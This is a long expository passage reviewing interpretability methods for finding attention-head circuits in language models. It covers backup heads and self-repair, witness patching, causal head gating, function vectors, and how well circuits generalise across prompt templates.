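Template studies face the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model then showed other heads writing the name. The published circuit lists the eight with the largest direct effect as its backup name movers.

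Before the ablation, these heads behave in several different ways. Four closely resemble the ordinary name movers, and two attend equally to the recipient and the giver and copy both. One mostly copies the giver's name from its first mention, and another seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

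The label "backup" also covers both heads that respond to the ablation and heads that don't. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing name movers 9.6 and 9.9, or 10.0 in the layer above, cannot change the output of backup heads 9.0 and 9.7. Wang and colleagues selected the eight backup heads by their effect after the ablation, not by how much that effect had grown, so the eight can include heads that were contributing all along.

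In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues described a broader version of this, finding that later layers can compensate when a researcher ablates an entire layer. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways wrote the answer in parallel during step-by-step reasoning, so redundancy isn't limited to small models.

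Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured more closely how backup heads in GPT-2 small take over from the name movers. In their setup, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the backups, which were already active, about tripled from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

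To test whether this response keeps the model working, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs, so the backups could contribute as much as they normally do but no more. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' increased contribution accounts for part of the repair.

Some compensation happens without a backup head, because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Removing one head's output can therefore increase the effect of everything else in the stream. Gong and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the scaling factors fixed. The backup heads retained about 80% of their growth in importance, while the growth of other heads largely disappeared. This suggests that rescaling doesn't explain most of the backup heads' response, though it can make unrelated heads look like backups.

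### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares self-repair to a standard puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so the outcome doesn't depend on her throw even though she broke the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the outcome does depend on her throw.

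For a language model, this means patching a set of heads M while keeping some later components W at their values from the original prompt:

effect of M = Y(original run) − Y(original run with M patched and W held fixed)

Y is the logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the fixed components witnesses. When they scored the name movers without witnesses, the backups had a larger effect (0.74) than the primary heads (0.14). With witnesses, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

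Ordinary patching therefore ranked the two groups in the opposite order from their roles in the intact model. Both scores are correct. The score with witnesses measures how much a head contributes when nothing can react to its loss, while the score without them, 0.14, predicts the effect of removing the head.

### Scoring heads in groups

Researchers usually don't know in advance which components to hold fixed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average the effect over many choices of M and W, and call the result the witness-integrated set effect. Patching several heads together also exposes redundancy directly. In the two-head example, patching A alone has no effect, but patching A and B together changes the loss by 3.0.

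Random groups would rarely include the right combination. A group of 20 heads drawn from GPT-2 small's 144 contains any given pair less than 2% of the time. Their algorithm, JuntaLearner, therefore learns which heads to draw:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that sets how likely it is to be chosen.
2. Draw several groups of a fixed size, patch each one and measure the effect.
3. Use gradients to make heads from high-scoring groups more likely to be chosen.
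4. Repeat with smaller groups. For GPT-2 small, the sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

The large groups show the joint effects of heads, and the smaller ones help identify which heads were responsible. The final ranking comes from the gradients recorded along the way.

The algorithm mainly looks for sets whose removal does damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this necessity with a score they call kill:

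kill = (Y of the full model − Y with the circuit patched) / (Y of the full model − Y with all heads patched)

A kill score of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. But a circuit could achieve this by containing heads that the model needs for almost everything. A second score, net, measures specificity by subtracting the average damage to other tasks:

net = kill on the chosen task − average kill on the other tasks

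The formula caps the first term at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero. If removing a circuit gives kill scores of 0.9 on the names task and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three other tasks, the circuit's net score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

A method's kill and net scores can differ greatly. On Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of five tasks, but had a negative net score on three. It had ranked many of the same heads highly for different tasks. A single CHG fit also doesn't test whether a head is specific to one task. A head that the model needs for any English text would be classed as facilitating on every English dataset.

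JuntaLearner's advantage over simpler methods was modest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged scores over 15 model-task combinations, giving extra weight to small circuits. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 on kill and 0.48 on net, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for patching heads one at a time. Tuning JuntaLearner for each task raised its scores to 0.67 and 0.54. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed during training lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3, it improved net but lowered kill and faithfulness.

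Witnesses put the name movers back in the expected order, but using as many witnesses as possible didn't produce better circuits in the same model. Starting with large groups of heads and shrinking them helped more consistently, giving better estimated results on all three models than scoring single heads throughout.

We also should not expect one ranking to be best on every measure, because the smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour can differ from the smallest circuit whose removal disables it. In the two-head example, keeping A alone preserves the behaviour, but disabling it requires removing both A and B.

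### Which heads matter once others are gone?

Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads S that a researcher already considers important, and look for the heads that take over when S is removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives each remaining head u this score:

score of u = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

If S contains only A, then B scores 3.0 − 0 = 3.0, while an idle head C scores 0 − 0 = 0. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a head's own behaviour in the intact model can always tell heads like B and C apart. The two can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects until A is removed.

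The score measures necessity in a damaged model. It uses the change in the whole output distribution, so it doesn't require a right or wrong answer, but someone has to supply S. CHG doesn't need S because it removes heads until the remaining ones become necessary, but it doesn't show which removed head a remaining one has replaced.

With the three name movers as S, conditional co-ablation ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so 66.5% of the time. To test whether any similar damage would reveal the same heads, Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads at similar depths, with comparable effects on performance and output. Conditional co-ablation's figure then fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing.

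High agreement is partly expected because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. The freezing test is more independent. After the name movers were removed, freezing the method's top eight heads lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. However, the selected heads did not match the documented backups exactly. Removing the selected heads along with the name movers gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the documented backups along with the name movers. With random heads in place of the selected ones, the gap was 1.24, which is not much larger.

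The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with the amount of repair each head did in 12 further cases. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the method's chosen heads to an incomplete circuit always worked better than adding random ones. In a harder test, the chosen heads worked better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in five of the eight models.

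### A task with no obvious backup

Researchers cannot always find a backup for a behaviour. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models predict whether a person or a thing should come next. For example, a person should follow "The victim was examined by the", while a thing should follow "The victim was blinded by the". In each of four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 3B, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit that retained at least 85% of the behaviour.

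They then removed the whole circuit and searched again among the remaining connections. The best new circuit had a faithfulness of at most 0.0004. When they removed only the 20 highest-scoring connections, the best new circuit had a faithfulness between 0.02 and 0.06. Removing these 20 left less than 10% of the behaviour, while removing any other set of 20 they tried left at least 58%.

Repeating the original search with different random seeds and samples also gave very similar circuits, with an overlap between 0.8 and 1. This contrasts with the CHG results, but it doesn't show that the circuits are unique. EAP-IG doesn't remove heads as it searches, so the search doesn't involve choosing which of two substitutes to keep. A and B would probably each get the same score in every run, even if both scores were too low.

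Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that would appear only under another objective. The test could also miss backups that share a connection with the main route. The connection from the input to the first feed-forward layer had one of the highest scores in their circuits. If all routes to the answer depend on that layer, cutting this connection disables any backups too. The experiment therefore shows that the removed connections are necessary, but some of the heads after them could still replace one another.

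### Perfect circuits in tiny networks

Large models have too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

To find explanations, they first tested every subnetwork that might compute the function, then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Many different subnetworks reproduced the full network's output without error, and each could be read in several valid ways.

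They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the neurons led to the same output. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second false, or the reverse". Even with only two candidate algorithms, they found perfect matches for both, each in several places in the network.

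Méloux and colleagues describe such explanations as non-identifiable, meaning that the usual criteria can't determine which one is correct. Better optimisation would not solve this, because all the candidates already have perfect scores. The networks were tiny and computed only logical functions, so we can't infer from them how many circuits a language model has for a given task. But the results show that an explanation with a perfect score may not be unique, whether the researcher starts with a circuit or a hypothesis.

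Whether non-uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. Non-uniqueness can still cause trouble on that view, because explanations that give the same predictions for the intact model may give different ones for a modified model. In the two-head example, "A produces the answer" and "B produces the answer" give the same prediction until someone removes A.

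## What happens when both approaches are applied to the same tasks?

Heads that researchers find by patching also tend to score highly on facilitation in causal head gating (CHG). Nam and colleagues showed this by repeating two earlier patching studies in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 672 heads, and fitting gates on the same tasks. Their test supports both methods, but it can't show how many heads either one misses. The prompt pairs in the patching studies also let the researchers say what the heads do, as well as which heads are involved.

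### Heads that carry a task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies how a model works out a task from examples. It focuses on six word tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming countries' capitals, translating from English to French, putting verbs into the past tense, and making nouns plural. An antonym prompt lists word pairs such as "hot" and "cold", then gives a new word.

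The counterfactual prompts contain the same words with the answers shuffled. "Hot" might now come with "small" and "big" with "cold", which leaves no relation to infer. For each head, the procedure has three steps:

1. Average the head's output at the last token over many intact prompts for the task.
2. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, with the head's output replaced by this average.
3. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

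effect of a head = P(correct answer, head patched) − P(correct answer, head not patched)

Averaging over many prompts mostly removes the particular words and keeps what the prompts share, which is the task. The measure doesn't require choosing a wrong answer. It tests whether a head can help restore the behaviour, not whether the model needs that head.

Todd and colleagues then averaged each head's effect over tasks, which favours heads that help with many of them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later used the same score with 37 tasks.

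Todd and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effects in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 448 heads. For each task, they added up these heads' average outputs to get what they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model made GPT-J perform the task without examples. Average accuracy across the six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in the middle of a sentence. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

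Todd and colleagues conclude that these heads carry a representation of the task, and that later parts of the model perform the task. Part of their evidence is that adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, as we would expect if it has to trigger further processing.

Using shuffled prompts as the comparison limits which heads this method can find. When the capital cities in a prompt are shuffled, the answers are still capital cities, so the prompt still shows what kind of answer to give. GPT-J got 39.1% of the shuffled prompts right across the six tasks. A head that only conveys "the answer is a city" may behave similarly on shuffled and unshuffled prompts, and so score low.

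### Heads that apply an abstract rule

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses a more abstract task. Each prompt shows two three-word sequences that follow the same rule, either ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"), and then the first two words of a third sequence. The words are random, so the model can't rely on familiar associations. Llama3-70B completed the third sequence correctly 95% of the time.

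The team started with a hypothesis about the mechanism. Symbol abstraction heads would label words by their role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads would predict the role of the missing word. Retrieval heads would then find the word that has this role in the unfinished sequence. To test this, the researchers needed prompts that separate a word from its role. Here is the design, shortened to one complete sequence per prompt:

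| | Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lamp river lamp, cloud spoon … | ABA | cloud |
| Other rule, same answer | river lamp lamp, spoon cloud … | ABB | cloud |
| Same rule, other answer | lamp river lamp, spoon cloud … | ABA | spoon |

Suppose we patch a head's output from the "other rule" prompt into the original. If the head carries the answer word, nothing changes, because the answer is "cloud" in both prompts. If it carries the role of the missing word, the patch replaces A with B, so the model should answer "spoon", which is B in the original prompt.

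Patching from the "same rule" prompt has the opposite effect. Patching a head that carries the role changes nothing, while patching one that carries the word switches the answer to "spoon".

Yang and colleagues scored each head by how far patching moved the logit difference towards the predicted new answer. Abstraction heads had their effect at the last word of each complete sequence, while symbolic induction heads had theirs at the end of the prompt. The attention patterns also matched the hypothesis. Ablating the top-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. When the researchers ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the heads in the model to do as much damage.

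They add that the roles are not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two types also contain traces of the particular words.

The three-stage mechanism describes how that model solves the task, but other models can solve it differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. These also developed abstraction heads, three of them in one layer, but Li and Webb found no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the models stored the last two words in separate parts of the residual stream, and a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct one to where the output layer could read it. Both kinds of model solve the task, so we can't infer which mechanism a model uses from its good performance.

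### How strong is the overlap?

Nam and colleagues repeated both patching procedures in their smaller Llama model. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean on the word tasks, or statistically significant on the rule tasks. The heads found by patching had higher facilitation scores than the other heads, for both the word tasks (t = 8.52) and the rule tasks (t = 11.18).

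A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. Values this large make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't show how big the difference is or how many heads account for it. The reported degrees of freedom, 23.05 and 53.77, are fractional, which normally indicates Welch's t-test. In that test, the smaller group can have at most one more member than the degrees of freedom. If Nam and colleagues used it, patching probably found at most 24 heads on the word tasks and at most 54 on the rule tasks.

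They describe patching as precise but not very sensitive, meaning that it finds few irrelevant heads but misses many relevant ones, and CHG as the reverse. This is plausible, but they give no figures for precision or sensitivity, and we can't get them from the t-tests. Suppose patching finds 20 of the 672 heads, and CHG gives 400 heads a facilitation score of at least 0.5, including 18 of those 20. CHG would then have recovered 90% of the heads found by patching, but about 12 of any 20 randomly chosen heads would also score that high. We also wouldn't know whether patching had missed the other 382 heads or CHG had included them by mistake.

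Nam and colleagues also compared each head's best score over ten runs for each word task and 20 for each rule task. Taking the best of several runs makes high scores more likely. If a head facilitates in 10% of runs by chance, it has a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten runs and an 88% chance in 20.

Using each head's best score across runs didn't create the difference between the groups, because every head was scored the same way. It may have narrowed the gap, since scores can't exceed 1. The overlap is therefore probably real, but a high best score is weak evidence about any single head. The share of runs in which a head facilitates would be more informative.

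A more serious problem is that heads that matter for almost any text could score well with both methods. One could check this by comparing the patching results with facilitation scores from an unrelated dataset. If the association were just as strong, it would mostly reflect the heads' general importance.

The two tests may also be less independent than they look. In Llama3-70B, Yang and colleagues used the rule tasks to measure how well each head served as a symbolic induction head and as a function-vector head. The two scores correlated at 0.82, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of head are essentially the same. The correlation with ordinary induction heads was only 0.13. If this also holds in the smaller model and across tasks, part of the second result repeats the first.

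We should expect some disagreement between the methods even if neither makes a mistake. CHG can identify heads that help with any part of producing an antonym, from working out the task to formatting the answer. Patching from intact into shuffled prompts mainly identifies heads that help work out the task, because the new word and the format are the same in both prompts. A head that helps recall opposites could therefore facilitate without being a function-vector head.

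### Contrasting two datasets

Contrastive CHG is Nam and colleagues' attempt to separate these parts. It uses two versions of a task that share most of the work but differ in one respect. In their experiment, one version gives ten examples and no explanation. The other gives a written instruction, such as "Given an input word, generate the word with opposite meaning", followed by a single example. The method then looks for one set of gates that keeps the model good at one version and makes it bad at the other:

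contrastive loss = L(retained dataset) − L(forgotten dataset)

L is the CHG objective from before, including its regularisation term. Gradient descent lowers the total by keeping the retained answers likely and making the forgotten ones unlikely. A head that both versions need should stay open, because closing it would also harm the retained version, while a head that only the forgotten version needs can close.

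The formula has a problem as printed. The regularisation term depends only on the gates and on λ, which are the same in both halves, so it cancels:

contrastive loss = next-token loss on the retained dataset − next-token loss on the forgotten dataset

Nam and colleagues specify a negative λ to favour removing heads, but λ has no effect in this formula. Presumably their software applies the term only once. Without that term, the gates would not show which heads are idle.

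The forgetting term also has no limit, because a loss can keep growing as a probability approaches zero. Suppose the gates have already lowered the probability of the right answer on the forgotten version to 0.01. Lowering it further to 0.0001 improves the objective by 4.6 but makes almost no difference to accuracy. Letting the probability on the retained version fall from 0.98 to 0.2 worsens the objective by only 1.6. The two changes together improve the objective, so gradient descent would make both, even though the second ruins performance on the retained version. Capping the forgetting term would prevent this.

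Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five of the six word tasks and tested them on the sixth. They repeated this with each task held out in turn and in both directions, first forgetting the ten-example version and then the instruction version. The held-out task is the best part of the design, because gates that only blocked the vocabulary of the five training tasks should have had little effect on a new one.

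Performance on the forgotten version collapsed, falling to zero when this was the ten-example version. The retained version did not always survive. The table shows where Nam and colleagues describe it as robust on the held-out task:

| Held-out task | Examples retained, instruction forgotten | Instruction retained, examples forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Not robust | Not robust |
| Capitalize | Robust | Not robust |
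| Country-capital | Not robust | Robust |
| English-French | Robust | Robust |
| Present-past | Robust | Robust |
| Singular-plural | Robust | Not robust |

The separation can be uneven, as it was on the singular-plural task. When the gates retained the examples, accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%, while accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%. When they retained the instructions instead, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also dropped, to 21%. The heads the model uses to infer this task from examples seem to overlap with those it needs for the instruction version, though the unlimited forgetting term may have caused some of the drop.

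Only two of the six tasks showed a clean separation in both directions between following instructions and learning from examples. Antonyms, which Nam and colleagues use to motivate the method, showed a clean separation in neither direction. They conclude that the circuits for following instructions and learning from examples may be separable, depending on the task. But the experiment compares ten unexplained examples with an instruction and one example, so the model may use examples in both versions.

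The results on the forgotten version are weak evidence on their own, because closing almost any important heads would bring accuracy to zero. The evidence for separate circuits comes from the retained version. Testing the gated model on unrelated text, such as ordinary prose, would also help show whether the gates caused wider damage.

Unlike plain CHG, contrastive CHG uses a controlled contrast. It compares two datasets, whereas patching compares two prompts. This looser contrast is easier to build because the prompts don't need matching lengths or positions, and no activations are moved between them. However, it shows only which heads the model needs more for one dataset than for the other, and the researcher has to infer the reason from how the datasets differ.

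A researcher can also build the contrast into the loss. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) adapts CHG to study why models give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. It replaces next-token loss with a loss based on the margin between committing to an answer and abstaining, and adds gates for the feed-forward layers. A head's score should then not rise just because the head makes both responses more likely.

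### Learning a mask on prompt pairs

Joint optimisation, the other main feature of CHG, is also useful in patching studies. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model finds a particular kind of item in a list, such as the fruit. They noticed heads in the middle layers that attend from the end of the prompt to the matching item. They hypothesised that a head's query, which determines where it attends, encodes the criterion "is this a fruit?".

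To test this, they took the query from a prompt that asks for a fruit and patched it into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in a different list, which also contained a fruit. If the query encodes the criterion, the head should then attend to the fruit instead of the vehicle, and it did.

Patching one head was often too weak to change the model's answer, because other filter heads and backup mechanisms worked against it. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore learned a mask over all the heads at once:

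query = mask × query from the fruit prompt + (1 − mask) × query from the vehicle prompt

Gradient descent chose the masks that made the fruit most likely and the other items on the list unlikely, with a penalty for using many heads. This search resembles CHG, but a mask of 0 leaves the head unchanged and a mask of 1 replaces its query with the one from the other prompt. A successful mask can therefore show something that a set of CHG gates can't, which is that the selected queries contain enough information to change which kind of item the model selects.

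With the selected heads patched, the model chose the item that fitted the transferred criterion, such as being a fruit, on 86% of test prompts. The same heads worked almost as well for finding people by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and hardly at all for finding words that rhyme (4%). They also worked across languages and list formats.

They mostly failed when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to check each item as it reads it and store the result with the item, so it relies less on searching the list at the end. A researcher who tested only prompts with the list first would have missed this second method.

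### Heads that work against the answer

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the study of GPT-2 small) used pairs of prompts to show that some heads push against the task that the examples demonstrate. It tested three Pythia models on number pairs labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, for example A if the sum is above 7. Each prompt had four labelled number pairs and a fifth for the model to label.

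The first step was a screen for heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the example labels. This left 20 to 30 candidates for each model and task. The second step used pairs of prompts that ended in the same question but demonstrated different rules. It measured how much of the change in the logit difference each head could produce through its direct route to the output:

head's share = (R with the head patched − R on the other-rule prompt) / (R on the original prompt − R on the other-rule prompt)

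R is the logit difference between the two labels. Suppose R is 1.0 on the original prompt and −1.0 on the other, a gap of 2. If patching one head into the other prompt raises R to −0.8, the head's share is 0.2 / 2 = 0.1. If patching lowers R to −1.2, the share is −0.1. Wang calls heads with a share of at least 0.05 "writers" and those with a share of −0.05 or below "cancellers".

On new prompts, these labels correctly predicted the effect of removing each group. In the smallest model, on one of the two rule families, removing the writers lowered the logit difference by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing all 14 heads at once barely changed it, so someone who ran only that ablation would have concluded that the heads don't matter.

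Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. However, the intact models could barely do the tasks. They scored between 54.6% and 60.8%, and guessing would give about 50% if the labels were balanced. The cancellers might have a different role in a model that did the tasks well.

CHG would probably score heads like these as interfering, but the prompt pairs add evidence that the head's effect depends on the demonstrated rule. Wang also took the strongest canceller in each case, kept its attention weights fixed, and shuffled the information it read from different positions. This removed 52% to 83% of its negative contribution, so the effect depends on what the head reads at each position and is not a constant bias.

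The heads' roles depended on the task here too. Removing one group of cancellers lowered the logit of the correct answer by 1.56 on antonym prompts, so these heads were helping with antonyms.

Todd and colleagues' method might not have selected the same heads, because Wang used a different screen. Todd's rule takes the heads with the largest positive effects, so it would tend to leave out heads that cancel the effects of others. Still, Wang's result shows that a group of heads that respond to the task can contain strong opposing effects that the group's total effect hides.

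### Using the scores without an explanation

Head scores can be useful even if nobody knows what the heads do. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used CHG to reduce overconfident errors in multiple-choice tests. Their method, CoCHI, sorts a sample of typically fewer than 50 questions into four classes by whether the model was right and whether its confidence was at least 0.5. It then fits gates separately for each class, using the model's own answers as targets.

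This gives two sets of heads to consider removing, those that facilitate confident wrong answers and those that don't facilitate confident right ones. CoCHI ranks both sets together and switches off the top few heads, usually six to eight, for every question.

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.049 with CoCHI and 0.057 with temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales all the logits by one number. Accuracy was about the same, at 61% and 60%. The improvement in calibration error was larger on a medical test, from 0.056 to 0.037.

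One of Ren and colleagues' own experiments counts against the idea that CoCHI finds the heads that cause overconfidence and switches them off. When they switched off only the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and calibration became much worse. A random mask of the same size did similar damage, with an accuracy of 21%.

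We should expect this given how CHG works. To reproduce a confident wrong answer, the model still has to process the question, compare the options and output a letter. The heads that perform these steps will facilitate wrong answers as well as right ones.

The ranking doesn't isolate the cause either. CoCHI ranks each head by the larger of its two gate values, which is near 1 both for heads the task depends on and for heads it doesn't use. The top few may therefore include heads that make little difference to the answers in that class.

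CoCHI also uses the label "interfering" differently from CHG. It applies the label to a head whose gate closes under pressure to remove heads and stays open under pressure to keep them, a pattern that Nam and colleagues call irrelevant. This doesn't affect the final mask, because CoCHI groups all non-facilitating heads together. But Ren and colleagues report that switching off the "interfering" heads from confident right answers lowered accuracy to 43%, and most of those heads would be irrelevant under CHG's definition.

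An engineer who wants better calibration can still test whether the mask works on new questions and use it if it does, even though the mask doesn't explain why the model was overconfident.

### Screen, contrast, then patch

Nam and colleagues recommend CHG for exploration, alongside hypothesis-driven methods such as patching. In practice, a researcher could combine them in three steps:

1. **Screen with next-token loss.** Fit gates on the dataset with several seeds, and rank heads by how often they facilitate, not by their best score. Then remove the top-ranked heads and measure the loss on new text to confirm that they matter.
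2. **Contrast two datasets.** Choose two versions of the task that differ in one part of the work, and fit gates that keep one and disable the other. Test the gates on a held-out task, and on something unrelated to check for general damage. If the two versions don't separate, the heads may be shared, and a different contrast may work better.
3. **Patch the remaining candidates.** Write prompt pairs for which two explanations of a head predict different answers, as Yang and colleagues did for words and roles. Patch the candidates individually and together, in case single heads are too weak to change the answer. Also patch some heads that the screen rejected, because it may have missed useful ones.

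The first two steps reduce the number of heads to study and suggest which part of the task those heads serve. The third can test what information the heads carry, but it requires a part of the task simple enough for controlled prompts. For long mathematical solutions, that might mean isolating a single operation, such as carrying a digit in addition.

Nam and colleagues had most of what they needed to compare the two approaches on the word tasks. In the same model, they used patching to find function-vector heads and contrastive CHG to find heads that the model needs for learning from ten examples. If Todd and colleagues are right about what function-vector heads do, many heads should appear in both lists, but Nam and colleagues don't report whether they do.

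## Does a circuit found with one template hold for other prompts?

A circuit found with one template often holds only in part for other prompts. Rai and colleagues extracted circuits from 32 versions of four standard tasks and tested them on other versions of the same task. Only 43 of 136 pairs of versions had circuits that each worked about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit did. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier study, from 2024, in which the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

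It's less clear whether a different circuit for a reworded prompt also means a different mechanism. Circuits with quite different connections can do the same job, and the same head can do its job in different ways.

### Trying a circuit on another version of its task

The four tasks were the Mary-and-John task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". Each version of a task changed one thing. Some versions made the task more complex, for example by using three people instead of two. Others changed the wording or word order, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X".

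For every version, the researchers ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, on 600 prompts and kept the highest-scoring 5% of connections. To see whether circuit i worked on version j, they compared it with version j's own circuit on 200 new prompts:

shortfall = faithfulness of circuit j on version j − faithfulness of circuit i on version j

A shortfall counted as a failure if it was larger than the noise estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, leaving out tasks that a model did badly.

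| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

A circuit can become much less faithful even when the change to the prompt looks trivial. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The sentences had the same form, and only the position of the right answer differed. Transfer weakened steadily as the tested position moved further from the one used to find the circuit.

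One-way transfer was the most common result. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two did not work on sums of three. This could be because adding three numbers requires everything that adding two does, plus something more. Rai and colleagues also allow that the two versions may use distinct mechanisms with some parts in common.

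Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The counting rule also treats a drop just above the noise the same as a drop of 0.66.

What counts as the same task is also debatable. Rai and colleagues say that their passive version of the Mary-and-John task keeps the roles of giver and recipient. But in "John was given a drink by", the missing name is the giver's, not the recipient's. The rule "output the name that appears only once" still gives the right answer, so the passive version is the same task if that rule defines the task, but not if the grammar does.

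### Rewording can change almost every connection

Méloux and colleagues noticed that paraphrasing the prompts can change the circuit that EAP-IG returns, an effect researchers now call rephrasing variance. Wu and colleagues later looked for the cause by using CEAP, their own scoring method, to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompts tested subject-verb agreement. For example, "The book on the table" should lead to a singular verb.

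In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and on the Mary-and-John task and the task about years.

They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because nobody can list every possible template. This would matter to anyone who wants to control a model by adjusting a circuit. In one example, they patched a circuit from one sentence into another to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular verb.

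Wu and colleagues see this as a shortcoming of the models as well as of the search methods. A person can apply one rule to every wording of a task, so a model with a separate circuit for each wording seems to have learned the same thing several times. They therefore tested whether weight-sparse models, which are transformers trained with most of their weights at zero, avoid the problem. Earlier work had found that these models have smaller circuits, and one explanation would be that a model with so few weights has to merge its circuits for different templates.

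The experiments on two small coding tasks gave little support to this idea. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount. Each remaining weight may simply serve more purposes. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

The word "unattainable" is too strong for these results. It would be justified if new templates kept adding connections that mattered. But the agreement templates fell into only two groups, and if most new wordings fell into the same two, a pair of circuits might cover the task well enough. Finding out would require testing many more templates.

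Wu and colleagues also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a single circuit by definition, but this would not help a researcher predict which circuit a new prompt will use. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to make that prediction yet.

Even when they fitted a circuit to a single prompt, its faithfulness score could be off by a factor of 20. These extreme scores mostly came from prompts where the score's denominator was near zero, the problem that Miller and colleagues had found. In absolute terms, the circuit's output tended to be closer to the model's on those prompts than on others. A very poor score on one reworded prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model handles it differently.

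### The same head, with different signals

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for one prompt at a time, using a single run of the model and no counterfactual. With their method, ACC++, they start with the heads that directly affect the answer and look for why each one attended where it did.

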